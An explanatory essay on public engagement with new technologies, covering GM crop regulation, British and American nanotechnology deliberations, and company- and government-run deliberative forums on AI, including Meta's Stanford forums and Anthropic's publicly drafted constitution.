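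At the European Parliament's request, the EU's more lightly regulated category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, according to the announcement reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those were the main features of the first GM crops. The announcement's examples of newer plants include low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize. Bauer's theory predicts this sort of shift, although breeders also had better tools by then and a warming climate to prepare for. The EU also keeps strict rules for crops with genes from species they could never interbreed with, and some people oppose these crops on moral grounds.

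Despite public pressure, food made from seed in the lighter category will not carry a label, although the seed itself will. A statement published as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders. In Vermont, opposition to GM food was no higher after shops began to label it, so legislators who omit labels to avoid alarming people may be worrying too much. They may also be removing a choice that makes people more willing to accept the technology.

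England changed its rules earlier, through the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023. Since November 2025, companies have been able to apply to sell plants whose genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding. The act does not exclude weedkiller-tolerant plants, and shops do not have to label the food. Scotland and Wales have kept the older rules. When the government consulted the public in 2021, most individuals who replied wanted gene-edited organisms to stay under the GM rules. These respondents were self-selected, as in 2003, and the government again went ahead despite the opposition.

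### Did resistance cost Europe useful crops?

Many scientists and politicians think resistance did more harm than good. In 2015 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for new rules. Innogen's *New House of Commons Report on GM Crops* (2015) quotes its chairman, Andrew Miller, as saying that opposition in many European countries rested on "values and politics, not science", that GM crops were no riskier than others, and that the EU's system had driven research abroad. He also complained that countries opposed to GM crops could block them in other countries. The EU addressed part of this complaint in March 2015 with a directive letting each government ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half of them did.

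Herring (2008), in *Opposition to transgenic technologies*, argued that the term "genetically modified organism" makes no biological sense, because it groups very different crops by how they were made. He thought the term was a powerful slogan for opponents and held back technology that poorer countries needed. The British trials support his point about grouping, since one GM crop was better for wildlife than its conventional equivalent and two were worse. Miller's remark about values is a weaker objection, because evidence of safety does not answer someone who opposes GM crops for giving a few companies control of seed supplies.

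The losses caused by resistance to GM crops depend on the crop and the country. The British government's 2003 study found that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only limited benefits, so Britain lost little at first by not growing them. It may have lost more later if companies stopped developing crops that would have suited British farms, but nobody can measure the value of crops that were never developed.

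The harm may have been greater in poorer countries. Beckett told MPs that one expert believed a reliable maize for African conditions could lift millions of people out of starvation. If European resistance delayed such a crop, the farmers who would have planted it suffered from a decision they had no say in. Most people in the MORI survey thought GM crops could help developing countries, but only 13% of those who sent in forms agreed.

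## Nanotechnology: engagement before the products arrived

Britain tried to hold its public debate on nanotechnology early. In 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the technology's possible effects on health, the environment and society, amid concern that it would meet the same public opposition as GM food. In July 2004 the two academies recommended holding a public debate while it could still inform the main decisions and before people had taken fixed positions.

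### What people took from the GM dispute

In a 2004 pamphlet for the think tank Demos, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued that Britain had debated GM crops too late to influence their development. They said protesters had objected both to the products and to how companies and governments chose which ones to develop, but a debate about planting finished crops left out the second objection. Wilsdon and Willis wanted the public to discuss the purposes of research before major commitments were made.

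According to *Moving engagement “upstream”?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007), the academies thought nanotechnology was at the right stage for public engagement because governments and companies had yet to make many of the important funding decisions, the more radical effects were still hypothetical, and few people in Britain had heard of the technology. But shops already sold skin creams and cleaning products containing manufactured nanoparticles, so the debate was early for some uses and late for others.

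The academies also ran a survey and two workshops. In the survey, people who could say what nanotechnology was were fairly positive about it. Workshop participants, who heard more about it and could question a scientist, were enthusiastic about the benefits but worried about long-term risks and who would control the technology. A poll on an unfamiliar technology may therefore be a poor guide to what people will think once they have discussed it.

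### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, explained in 1980 why the timing is difficult. A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to say where to steer it. By the time the effects are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

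Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, millions of people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

An early debate takes place while a technology is still easy to change, but it can't supply missing scientific knowledge. In 2005 toxicologists did not know what many manufactured nanoparticles would do in the body over decades. The public could still say which benefits would justify an unknown risk, who should bear it, and how much testing they wanted first.

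Collingridge's own advice was more about investment than debate. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably if a forecast proves wrong, and avoiding dependence on a few large, specialised installations. Failing to foresee a mistake matters less if the mistake is easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite the dilemma to justify upstream engagement but neglect these other remedies.

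### Six British projects

Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, set up the Nanotechnology Engagement Group in 2005 to learn from the first public engagement exercises on nanotechnology. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) reviewed six of them for the group.

| Project | Participants | Format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK | 16 residents of Calderdale, West Yorkshire | Ten evening sessions with six witnesses | Label nanoparticles and test them as new substances |
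| Small Talk | More than 1,200 people, mostly self-selected | 20 events, including lectures and panel debates | Generally positive, with worries about poor regulation |
| Nanodialogues | Small groups, including 13 residents of east London | Four exercises with different partners, from a regulator to Unilever | East London group: don't use nanoparticles to clean up land until more is known |
| Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability | Five focus groups | Two meetings each, then a day with scientists for some members | Concern grew as people learned about particular uses |
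| Citizen Science @ Bristol | 100 sixth-form students at one event | Games, talks and a vote | 43% put medical research first for funding |
| Democs | Small groups of players | A card game about policy | About 90% would let research proceed, with regulation alongside |

NanoJury UK was a citizens' jury, a kind of mini-public that hears witnesses and then gives a verdict. Cambridge University's nanoscience centre, Greenpeace, the *Guardian* newspaper and an ethics centre at Newcastle University organised it in the summer of 2005. The jurors first spent eight evenings on a subject they chose themselves, which was young people, exclusion and crime in their area. They then spent about 25 hours on nanotechnology, which the organisers had chosen.

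All the jurors agreed that the government should be more open about what it spent on nanotechnology and that public money should go to long-term problems such as health and the environment. They also made 14 recommendations that only some of them supported.

The projects recruited people in different ways. Many of those who came to Small Talk events regularly attended science lectures, and some paid for tickets. The organisers of Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability paid people to come and did not tell them the subject in advance. Gavelin and colleagues think this difference may explain why Small Talk found more support for the technology.

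The east London group considered a specific proposal to clean up contaminated land by injecting or spreading nanoparticles. Its members wanted companies that used nanotechnology in the environment to monitor it constantly for unexpected effects and adapt as circumstances changed. Collingridge had recommended something similar, but the group reached its view by questioning scientists and officials over three workshops.

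### Human enhancement in six American cities

The largest American exercise, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, concerned technologies that barely existed. Researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University held it in March 2008, on using nanotechnology and related sciences to enhance human abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, report that 74 people took part at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California.

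Participants read a 61-page briefing and met in person for a weekend. They then joined nine two-hour online sessions with people from the other sites. Experts took part in some of these sessions. At a second weekend, each site wrote its own recommendations. The organisers paid each participant $500 and gave them the same questionnaire before and after.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
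| Worried about these technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about them | 98% | 98% |
| Should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development | 39% | 53% |
| Government should guarantee access if enhancements cost too much | 57% | 63% |
| Average score on six factual questions | 4.0 | 5.3 |

Participants learned more and worried more, as the narrow-but-deep groups had done in the British GM debate. Their average support for government spending on the research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, so they still leaned slightly toward an increase.

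Before the forum, 55% of participants had no view on whether the risks of these technologies exceeded the benefits, and afterwards only 3% had none. The share who thought the benefits were greater doubled from 23% to 46%, and the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6% to 28%. A sponsor who cited only the first increase could report that deliberation had doubled support, although the ratio of supporters to opponents had fallen from almost four to one to less than two to one.

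NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* gives the simplest interpretation in its title, but the evidence for it is limited. The fall from 82% to 66% amounts to about 12 people, and the organisers had no comparison group that skipped the forum. The participants were volunteers, and 41% of them were liberal, compared with 25% of Americans.

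The briefing may also have caused some of the worry. It included fictional scenes set in the future, which scientists had checked for plausibility. In one, people with a brain chip found it hard to sleep and had to wear a magnetic device at night. In another, a company identified individuals from DNA in sewage. Participants were judging these particular stories as well as enhancement in general. After the forum, they opposed four of the five enhancements in the questionnaire and supported only implants that would catch diseases early.

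The Dutch government chose a looser format for its national dialogue, which ran from 2009 to 2011. An independent committee chaired by the economist Peter Nijkamp invited organisations to propose their own activities and funded some of them. This let more people help frame the subject than a single briefing would have. The title of the committee's final report translates roughly as "Responsibly onwards with nanotechnology", which implies that the country will proceed and advises it to do so responsibly.

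### What happened to the recommendations

Organisers of the British projects had trouble getting officials to use the results. A member of the government's coordinating group on nanotechnology attended the launch of NanoJury UK's recommendations in September 2005 and promised a formal reply, but the group had not delivered one when Gavelin and colleagues finished their report in 2007. The researchers found little evidence that any of the six projects had informed policy, although participants expected the projects to do so.

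This was partly because the recommendations did not match any one department's responsibilities. Officials wanted firm evidence about public opinion, while many organisers were mainly testing methods or studying how people form attitudes. According to the Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*, the government paid for Nanodialogues to find out whether upstream engagement was useful. Participedia, an online archive of public participation, holds a joint response from two research councils that took part in Nanodialogues, but the response alone does not show that they acted on it.

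When the public and experts give the same advice, it is also hard to tell whether the public influenced policy. The academies had already advised in 2004 that companies and researchers should avoid releasing nanoparticles into the environment until scientists knew more, and the east London group said much the same in 2006. The group also backed a scheme for companies to report their use of nanomaterials, which the environment department was already planning.

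Engagement had one small, traceable effect on research. At a workshop for Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability, a project by Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006) for Demos and Lancaster University, a woman asked scientists whether she should use sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children. They didn't know, but one of them later told Gavelin and colleagues that her question had led to a grant proposal on how cells respond to nanoparticles.

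Recruiters for the U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum told applicants that it would produce recommendations for policymakers. But it had no formal or direct link to any decision, according to *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*. Participants seem to have noticed this, since by the end they were less likely to believe that they could affect political outcomes, even though they felt more competent to discuss such issues.

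### The dialogue that shaped a funding call

The strongest case of a funder taking up public views is a British dialogue in 2008. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, planned to spend £15 million on nanotechnology for healthcare and needed to narrow the subject. Academics, doctors and industry representatives helped it identify six possible applications. The council then hired a research company to ask the public about them before it decided.

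The company held workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. In each city, 22 people met twice. Council staff attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the EPSRC and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, described the results in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Soft Machines, 2008).

Participants ranked early diagnosis first, because it would give people information they could act on, and better-targeted drugs for serious diseases second. They had the most doubts about "theranostics", devices that would sit in the body, detect a problem and release treatment automatically. Scientists were excited by theranostics, but Jones said the public thought it gave "too much control to a gadget" (Corbyn, 2008, *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*). The council's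 expert advisers recommended funding the public's top two choices, and the call for proposals covered both.

The dialogue took place while the EPSRC still had a real choice to make. Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, wrote that the dialogue had contributed to the decision alongside advice from researchers and users. He also wrote that the public had not halted a line of research, because the council would still consider proposals on theranostics and any other area of nanotechnology through its ordinary funding.

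It's harder to know what the advisers would have chosen without the dialogue. Their choices matched the public's, but early diagnosis and drug delivery are goals that doctors might have preferred anyway. The best evidence that the public made a difference is Jones's remark to Corbyn that the dialogue gave the council "something to think about which was not obvious". He was close to the process, so he was well informed but not impartial.

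Jones said he knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined funding. He did not expect the council to repeat it for every decision, because it was expensive and slow. Jack Stilgoe of Demos told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the funded projects looked. The council promised to pass the participants' concerns on to applicants, but that doesn't show that anyone designed a project differently.

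### Did engagement prevent a backlash?

Nanotechnology never met resistance on the scale of the GM dispute. Upstream engagement may be part of the reason, but three other explanations fit equally well.

Most people had barely heard of nanotechnology. The products were also mundane, and a shopper who bought a better sunscreen or a scratch-resistant coating had little reason to think of it as nanotechnology. There was no scandal comparable to mad cow disease to make people doubt official assurances.

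One episode in the United States supports the first explanation. In March 2010, AOL News published a series claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and death and that the federal government was doing little about it. The series alarmed promoters of the technology, and the government office that coordinated nanotechnology research replied quickly. *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) reports that the public took little notice of the series. Most people seem not to have heard the warning, whereas if engagement had calmed them, we would expect them to have heard it and judged it exaggerated.

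The British exercises were also too small to have calmed many people directly. Small Talk, the largest with a published attendance, reached about 1,200 people in a country of 60 million, many of whom already liked science. Engagement could also have prevented trouble by making the technology safer or its regulators more careful, but the six projects had little visible effect on policy, and governments were taking precautions for other reasons. For instance, US federal spending on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, though the 2010 figure was only about 5% of the nanotechnology research budget.

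To test the claim, researchers would need similar countries with the same products and news, only some of which had engaged the public early. The United States is a poor comparison for Britain because it also held a forum and spent public money on teaching people about nanotechnology. No other country is a good enough comparison to settle the question. A scandal could also still occur, which would suggest that the calm so far owed more to luck than to engagement.

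### What the critics say

One criticism is that the topic was too abstract. An evaluator told Gavelin and colleagues that some discussions had been "a bit flat" because it was hard to see what there was to discuss. "Nanotechnology" covers sunscreens, computer chips and cancer drugs, which have little in common except the size of their parts. Bosso suggests that it may make more sense to regulate materials by their use. The east London group similarly asked officials not to treat all nanotechnologies as one thing.

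Gavelin and colleagues reply that the broad answers are informative. Participants in the nanotechnology projects asked who would benefit, who was in charge and whether regulators could cope with surprises, as participants in the GM debates had. Gavelin and colleagues conclude that people bring underlying values to any new technology and that governments should take these seriously. But the answers could also be similar because the organisers asked about social and ethical implications each time. The healthcare dialogue is better evidence that the public can contribute something specific, since a general discussion would probably not have revealed the difference between early diagnosis and theranostics.

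Critics also object that sponsors frame the subject. The British government wanted public dialogue to help with "securing a future for nanotechnologies", and experts helped choose the six healthcare topics. Participants were not asked whether the £15 million should go to nurses instead, or to research that didn't involve nanotechnology. Genus and Stirling cite research that found such exercises marginal because the key commitments are often made elsewhere and earlier.

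The organisers may have had to keep the question narrow for the answers to have influence. The jurors in Calderdale and the American participants had much more freedom to raise their own concerns, but no official had to act on what they said. The people in the healthcare workshops were given six options, and their answers were to inform a pending funding decision. Gavelin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and advise organisers to say openly which aim comes first.

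The most serious charge against engagement is that it is a way of obtaining consent. Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* traces this suspicion to exercises with no clear purpose, which let cynics conclude that they only add "a gloss of legitimacy" to decisions already taken. Gavelin and colleagues recommend that institutions reply formally, saying what they will act on, what they won't, and why. Participants' expectations were modest. One said the exercise would still be a success if officials considered the group's views and disagreed. Another thought that letting the group make the decision would be "a step too far".

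Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University and a leading critic of the deficit model, has warned that some supporters of upstream engagement misunderstand it as an early warning system. They see it as a way for a government or company to learn what people will object to and prepare its response. Wynne argues that engagement should instead open the purposes and assumptions behind the research to challenge, including those of the people who commission the exercise. If organisers only want to predict and manage reactions, they still see the public as the problem. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon describe the related danger that officials will stop blaming opposition on too little understanding of science and start blaming it on too little engagement.

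An early warning system might not work well anyway. The organisers of Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability doubted that people had ready-made attitudes to a technology they had never heard of, and the different results from different audiences suggest they were right. Officials who record only people's reactions also miss the reasons for them. An official who learned only that people disliked theranostic devices might look for a more reassuring name, while one who learned that people wanted to stay in control of their own treatment could fund something else, such as tests that give patients information and leave the decision to them.

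## Organised deliberation on AI: how views moved and what followed

AI companies have helped organise some of the largest public deliberations on AI. Meta held a forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab every autumn from 2023 to 2025, and five other companies joined the last one. Universities and governments have run smaller exercises in Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and elsewhere. Where organisers measured opinion before and after, participants usually became more favourable to AI, and in several exercises they also wanted more control over it. Far fewer organisers can name a change that resulted from what participants said.

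### Company forums on AI agents

In November 2025, Stanford ran a deliberative poll in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave. Agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as placing an order and paying for it. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere took part in the project. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing papers for balance and accuracy, and some of them answered participants' questions in live sessions.

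According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants were happy for agents to do low-risk jobs but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents protected their privacy and had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing from location or language.

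The lab concluded that the public needs to understand agents better and that education would help build trust, which is close to the deficit model. But the power to stop a riskier agent made participants more willing to accept it. Someone may want to approve every payment because they understand how an agent works.

The lab described agents as in an early phase, so the forum came earlier than most engagement on AI, but it was still not fully upstream. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it was joining the forum, and wrote that companies were already releasing agents and that "decisions are de facto being made".

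Meta's previous forum, in October 2024, brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 others as a control group. Participants considered 19 proposals and preferred those that let users choose what an agent remembers about them. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries came to see much more benefit in AI and used it more. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

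### The 2023 forum and its control group

The October 2023 forum has the most detailed published figures of the company forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed AI chatbots online over a weekend. Meta chose the countries, and the polling company YouGov recruited the participants from its panels. An advisory committee checked the briefing papers, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals.

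Small groups met by video, and software moderated their discussions. It gave each speaker up to 45 seconds before the next person in the queue, prompted quiet members to speak, and moved the group through the agenda. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts.

| Country | Thought AI had a positive impact | Would let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user | Would let them if the user knows and can delete the history |
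|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78% → 82% | 42% → 30% | 77% → 83% |
| Germany | 56% → 61% | 34% → 25% | 78% → 81% |
| Spain | 66% → 75% | 45% → 38% | 75% → 88% |
| United States | 50% → 54% | 44% → 34% | 67% → 78% |

In all four countries, participants became more positive about AI and less willing to let companies secretly use their conversations. So the same people can come to view AI more favourably and want firmer limits on it over a single weekend. However, these limits concerned how a company designs its product, and the agenda did not include a proposal on what the law should require.

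Participants did not always favour the strictest option. Before the forum, 34% of American participants wanted a chatbot to remind users with every answer that it is a machine. Afterwards 19% did, and more preferred a periodic reminder or a single notice at registration. But the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%.

Some of these changes would have happened without the forum. The 1,108 people in the control group took the same two surveys without a briefing or discussion. On a scale from 0 to 10, American participants' support for the secret use of conversations fell by 0.97 points, 0.60 points more than the control group's. The control group's support therefore fell by about 0.37 points, nearly two-fifths as much. In Germany the control group moved about half as much as the participants, and the difference between the two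 could be due to chance.

Answering a survey can change opinions by making people think about a question or notice it in the news. In one German result, forum participants hardly changed their minds about letting people use a chatbot to help with a relationship without telling the other person, but the control group became clearly more opposed. The forum therefore seems to have increased support compared with the control group, but most of this apparent effect comes from the control group's change.

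Chang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two groups' changes on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. With nearly 40 proposals in each country, we would expect about two such results by chance, so the American evidence is weak. The comparison covers only the proposals, so we cannot tell how much of the 4-to-9-point rise in positive views of AI came from the forum.

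The participants and the control group may also have differed from the start. Stanford invited 3,974 people who had expressed interest, and 39% of them took part. Of the 1,502 people assigned to the control group, 74% completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more curious about AI than people willing to complete another survey.

### People who changed places

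Averages can also hide how much people changed. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, reanalysed the 2023 forum to find out whether deliberation changed who agreed with whom. They took pairs of participants and checked whether the one who was more favourable to a proposal beforehand was still more favourable afterwards. Ignoring ties, the measure they used, Kendall's rank correlation, is:

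τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

If everyone becomes one point more favourable, their ranking stays the same and τ is 1. If 80% of pairs keep their order and 20% swap, τ is 0.6.

The figure was lower among participants than in the control group on 93% of the questions, so deliberation changed how people ranked relative to one another more than answering two surveys did. In a larger forum on virtual worlds that Meta held in 2022, the figure was lower on 97% of the questions. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together, while deliberation made participants agree more on some questions and less on others.

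The lower τ is some evidence that the forums did more than push everyone towards the sponsor's view, because a uniform push would have left people in much the same order. But it doesn't show that people reasoned well. After hearing several hours of argument, participants might have been less sure of their answers, and so less consistent, without having been persuaded of anything.

Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberation among American students on climate and political reform. Groups tended to move towards the side their members had argued for, and more so when speakers gave reasons and examples. Saying something new made no comparable difference. If the same holds for AI, people change their minds in these discussions more because someone gives a good reason than because they learn a new fact. The researchers caution that these links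 are observational, as they did not vary the arguments at random.

### Government algorithms in Norway

The best evidence for the deficit model on AI comes from a deliberative poll in Norway in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked people about three possible uses of AI by state officials: deciding where to settle refugees, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and which prisoners to release on parole.

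The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population and recruited 207 of them. Of these, 118 read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts in a one-day event, while 89 only answered the surveys. The supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) gives the average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

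| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Participants' support rose 0.85 to 1.00 points more than the control group's, or roughly 0.6 to 0.75 standard deviations, a larger effect than McPhetres and colleagues' genetics lessons had. Support for using AI in parole decisions moved from slightly negative to slightly positive, but views on parole hardly changed when Margalit and Raviv gave American workers short expert comments. A day of discussion may change views more than a page of comments does, though the two studies also took place in different countries.

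Participants rated their own knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, and also their knowledge of the existing system, including how officials currently decide where refugees live. Learning about the existing system might explain part of the change in views. Someone who imagines a careful official weighing each refugee's wishes will probably dislike the idea of an algorithm, but she may reconsider after learning how the decisions are really made. If so, she changed her mind because of information about the government rather than about AI.

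Because the event combined reading, discussion and expert answers, the study can't show which of them changed people's minds. Participants were also better educated than those who didn't take part, with 61% having higher education compared with 36%. Arnesen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they weighted the answers to match the population on age, gender and county, but they did not weight for education. They asked only about support for particular uses, so the study doesn't show what participants thought about rules.

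### Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland

A citizens' assembly held over four days in November 2025 gave its members much more freedom to set the agenda. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers, based at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. About 10% answered a questionnaire, and 177 people volunteered for the assembly. The organisers then drew 40 members by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education, political views and region.

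The members heard from AI specialists and two members of parliament, then chose five issues of their own. They made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to check whether AI is used ethically. They summed up their position as "AI, good servant, bad master" and wanted people to be free not to use AI.

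The 39 members who completed a final questionnaire reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before. Members also asked for new restrictions on AI, but we can't tell whether the assembly increased their support for rules. Much of that support probably existed already, since 70% of respondents to a questionnaire sent out before the assembly wanted the authorities to control AI development strictly. There was no control group, and members may have viewed AI more favourably partly because they had spent four enjoyable days with the organisers.

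The AI Center had an interest in the outcome. Its own professor gave the main introduction to AI, and one proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, with the centre's university named as an example. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests they did not feel pushed, but people can't easily judge which topics or speakers an organiser has left out. An AI research centre would not obviously want the other proposals, such as the levy on AI providers.

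The centre describes the proposals as a basis for future debate and names no authority required to respond to them. The members addressed about half of the proposals to politicians and the rest to society at large, so their effect now depends largely on whether a politician chooses to take one up.

### Exercises linked to governments

Official sponsorship gives a mini-public a more direct route to a decision, though it doesn't guarantee one. The Belgian federal government used its 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU to hold a panel on AI, in which residents drawn by lot met over three weekends, overseen by a committee. The presidency lasted only six months and Belgium could not decide EU policy alone, so the government could pass on the panel's views but could not promise to carry them out.

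Stanford's deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law was well timed, but it was only one of several contributions to the debate. The state passed the law in 2024, requiring AI developers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of discrimination by algorithms, and later delayed its enforcement to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. Stanford ran the poll in October 2025, while the law's future was still undecided. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that make and use it.

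That same autumn, the state's governor, Jared Polis, called together advocates for business, education and consumer rights to end a two-year deadlock over the law. In March 2026 they agreed on a plan to replace it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The plan came from representatives of organised interests, so a match with what the poll's participants wanted would not be enough to show that the group had taken up their views.

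Open consultations reach far more people than assemblies do but require much less of each participant. In France, a group of companies and public bodies invited anyone to suggest online how AI could improve people's lives while limiting the risks. *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* reports that by October 2025, 33,922 people had taken part, making 1,025 proposals and casting 102,236 votes, or about three votes each. Voting on three suggestions takes a minute or two, so the results are closer to a poll of self-selected people than to the judgement of an assembly.

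Elsewhere, politicians and experts are still calling for a citizens' assembly on AI. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee on AI included one among the 85 recommendations in its first report (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). It repeated the recommendation in its second report, in June 2026, and its vice chair said the government must establish the assembly (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In Britain, a group of experts and organisations that met in Edinburgh called for a permanent assembly, according to University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

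### Writing a chatbot's principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could change an AI system. According to Tech Policy Press, they gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. During training, the model compares possible answers and learns to prefer those that fit the principles better. Anthropic had written its own list, so it could train one model on each list and compare the two models.

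The participants, all Americans, never met or debated. Each saw short statements about how a chatbot should behave, voted on them and could add new ones. They contributed more than 1,100 statements. The votes showed two groups with different outlooks, and the researchers kept the statements that had wide support in both. They then merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions that a model could use to choose between two answers.

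About half of the ideas on the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and disability was among the categories with the largest gaps.

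The test of uptake is easier to pass here than with GM crops or nanotechnology, because the researchers trained a second model for comparison that was meant to differ only in its list of principles. However, the two models could also differ by chance, and the final list depended on how the researchers merged and reworded statements as well as on the votes.

The method finds what people agree on and sets aside what they don't. This is sensible for a chatbot that must serve everyone, but the statements that divided the two groups may have needed discussion most. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, also looked for points of consensus, and used the language model GPT-4 to turn them into policy clauses. Experts and the public then revised the draft. The public voted on the final version, so people could reject a clause that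 no longer reflected what they meant.

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project also had Americans rank the risks of AI. Ranking is closer to setting priorities than agreeing on a list of principles is, because people have to put some risks below others. But it doesn't measure how much protection from one risk people would give up to reduce another. The organisation has since moved to repeated international surveys called Global Dialogues, including one on AI agents.

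### What the companies did with the answers

Some public input has reached models that people use. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to their constitution, and that the principle came from the 2023 exercise. This is a clear case of uptake because the change is specific, Anthropic credited public input at the time, and the public had stressed the principle more than the company had. The change is also small, since the rest of the public's list did not replace Anthropic's.

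OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in August 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It found that their answers mostly agreed with its written rules for the models, and it revised some passages where they differed. People answered individually, so this was a survey and not a deliberation, but the company said publicly which changes it had rejected.

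More often, participants recommend what a company already says it wants. After the 2025 forum, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which she listed as security, privacy and safeguards. Participants may have strengthened her case for that work inside the company, but a result that confirms a plan can't show that the public influenced it. The same is true of the east London nanotechnology group's 2006 advice.

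Meta described the findings of the same forum in March 2026 but did not name any product it had changed because of them. It may have made such changes without announcing them, but participants and others trying to judge whether the forum mattered have no way of knowing.

The table applies the five questions for any public exercise to the four with the clearest records.

| Exercise | When | Who framed it | Could people say no? | Who had to reply? | What changed |
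|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum on agents, 2025 | As companies released agents | Stanford and the companies, with outside checks on the briefing | To risky uses | Nobody named | No product change announced by Meta |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | After most people had tried AI | The AI Center chose the subject, members chose the issues | Yes, and they asked for limits | Nobody named | Proposals published |
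| Meta forum, 2023 | After chatbots were on the market | Meta and Stanford | To features of chatbots | Nobody named | No change reported with the results |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | After its chatbot was on the market | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, with participants adding statements | To kinds of behaviour | Anthropic trained the model itself | A test model, then one principle in Claude 3 |

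The companies say they hold these exercises to make better products. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, said technology serves people better when it reflects their feedback and expectations. Meta also says companies need to understand what people expect from agents that will act on their behalf. These commercial reasons are plausible, since a company that learns that customers want to approve payments can avoid building an agent they won't trust with a bank card.

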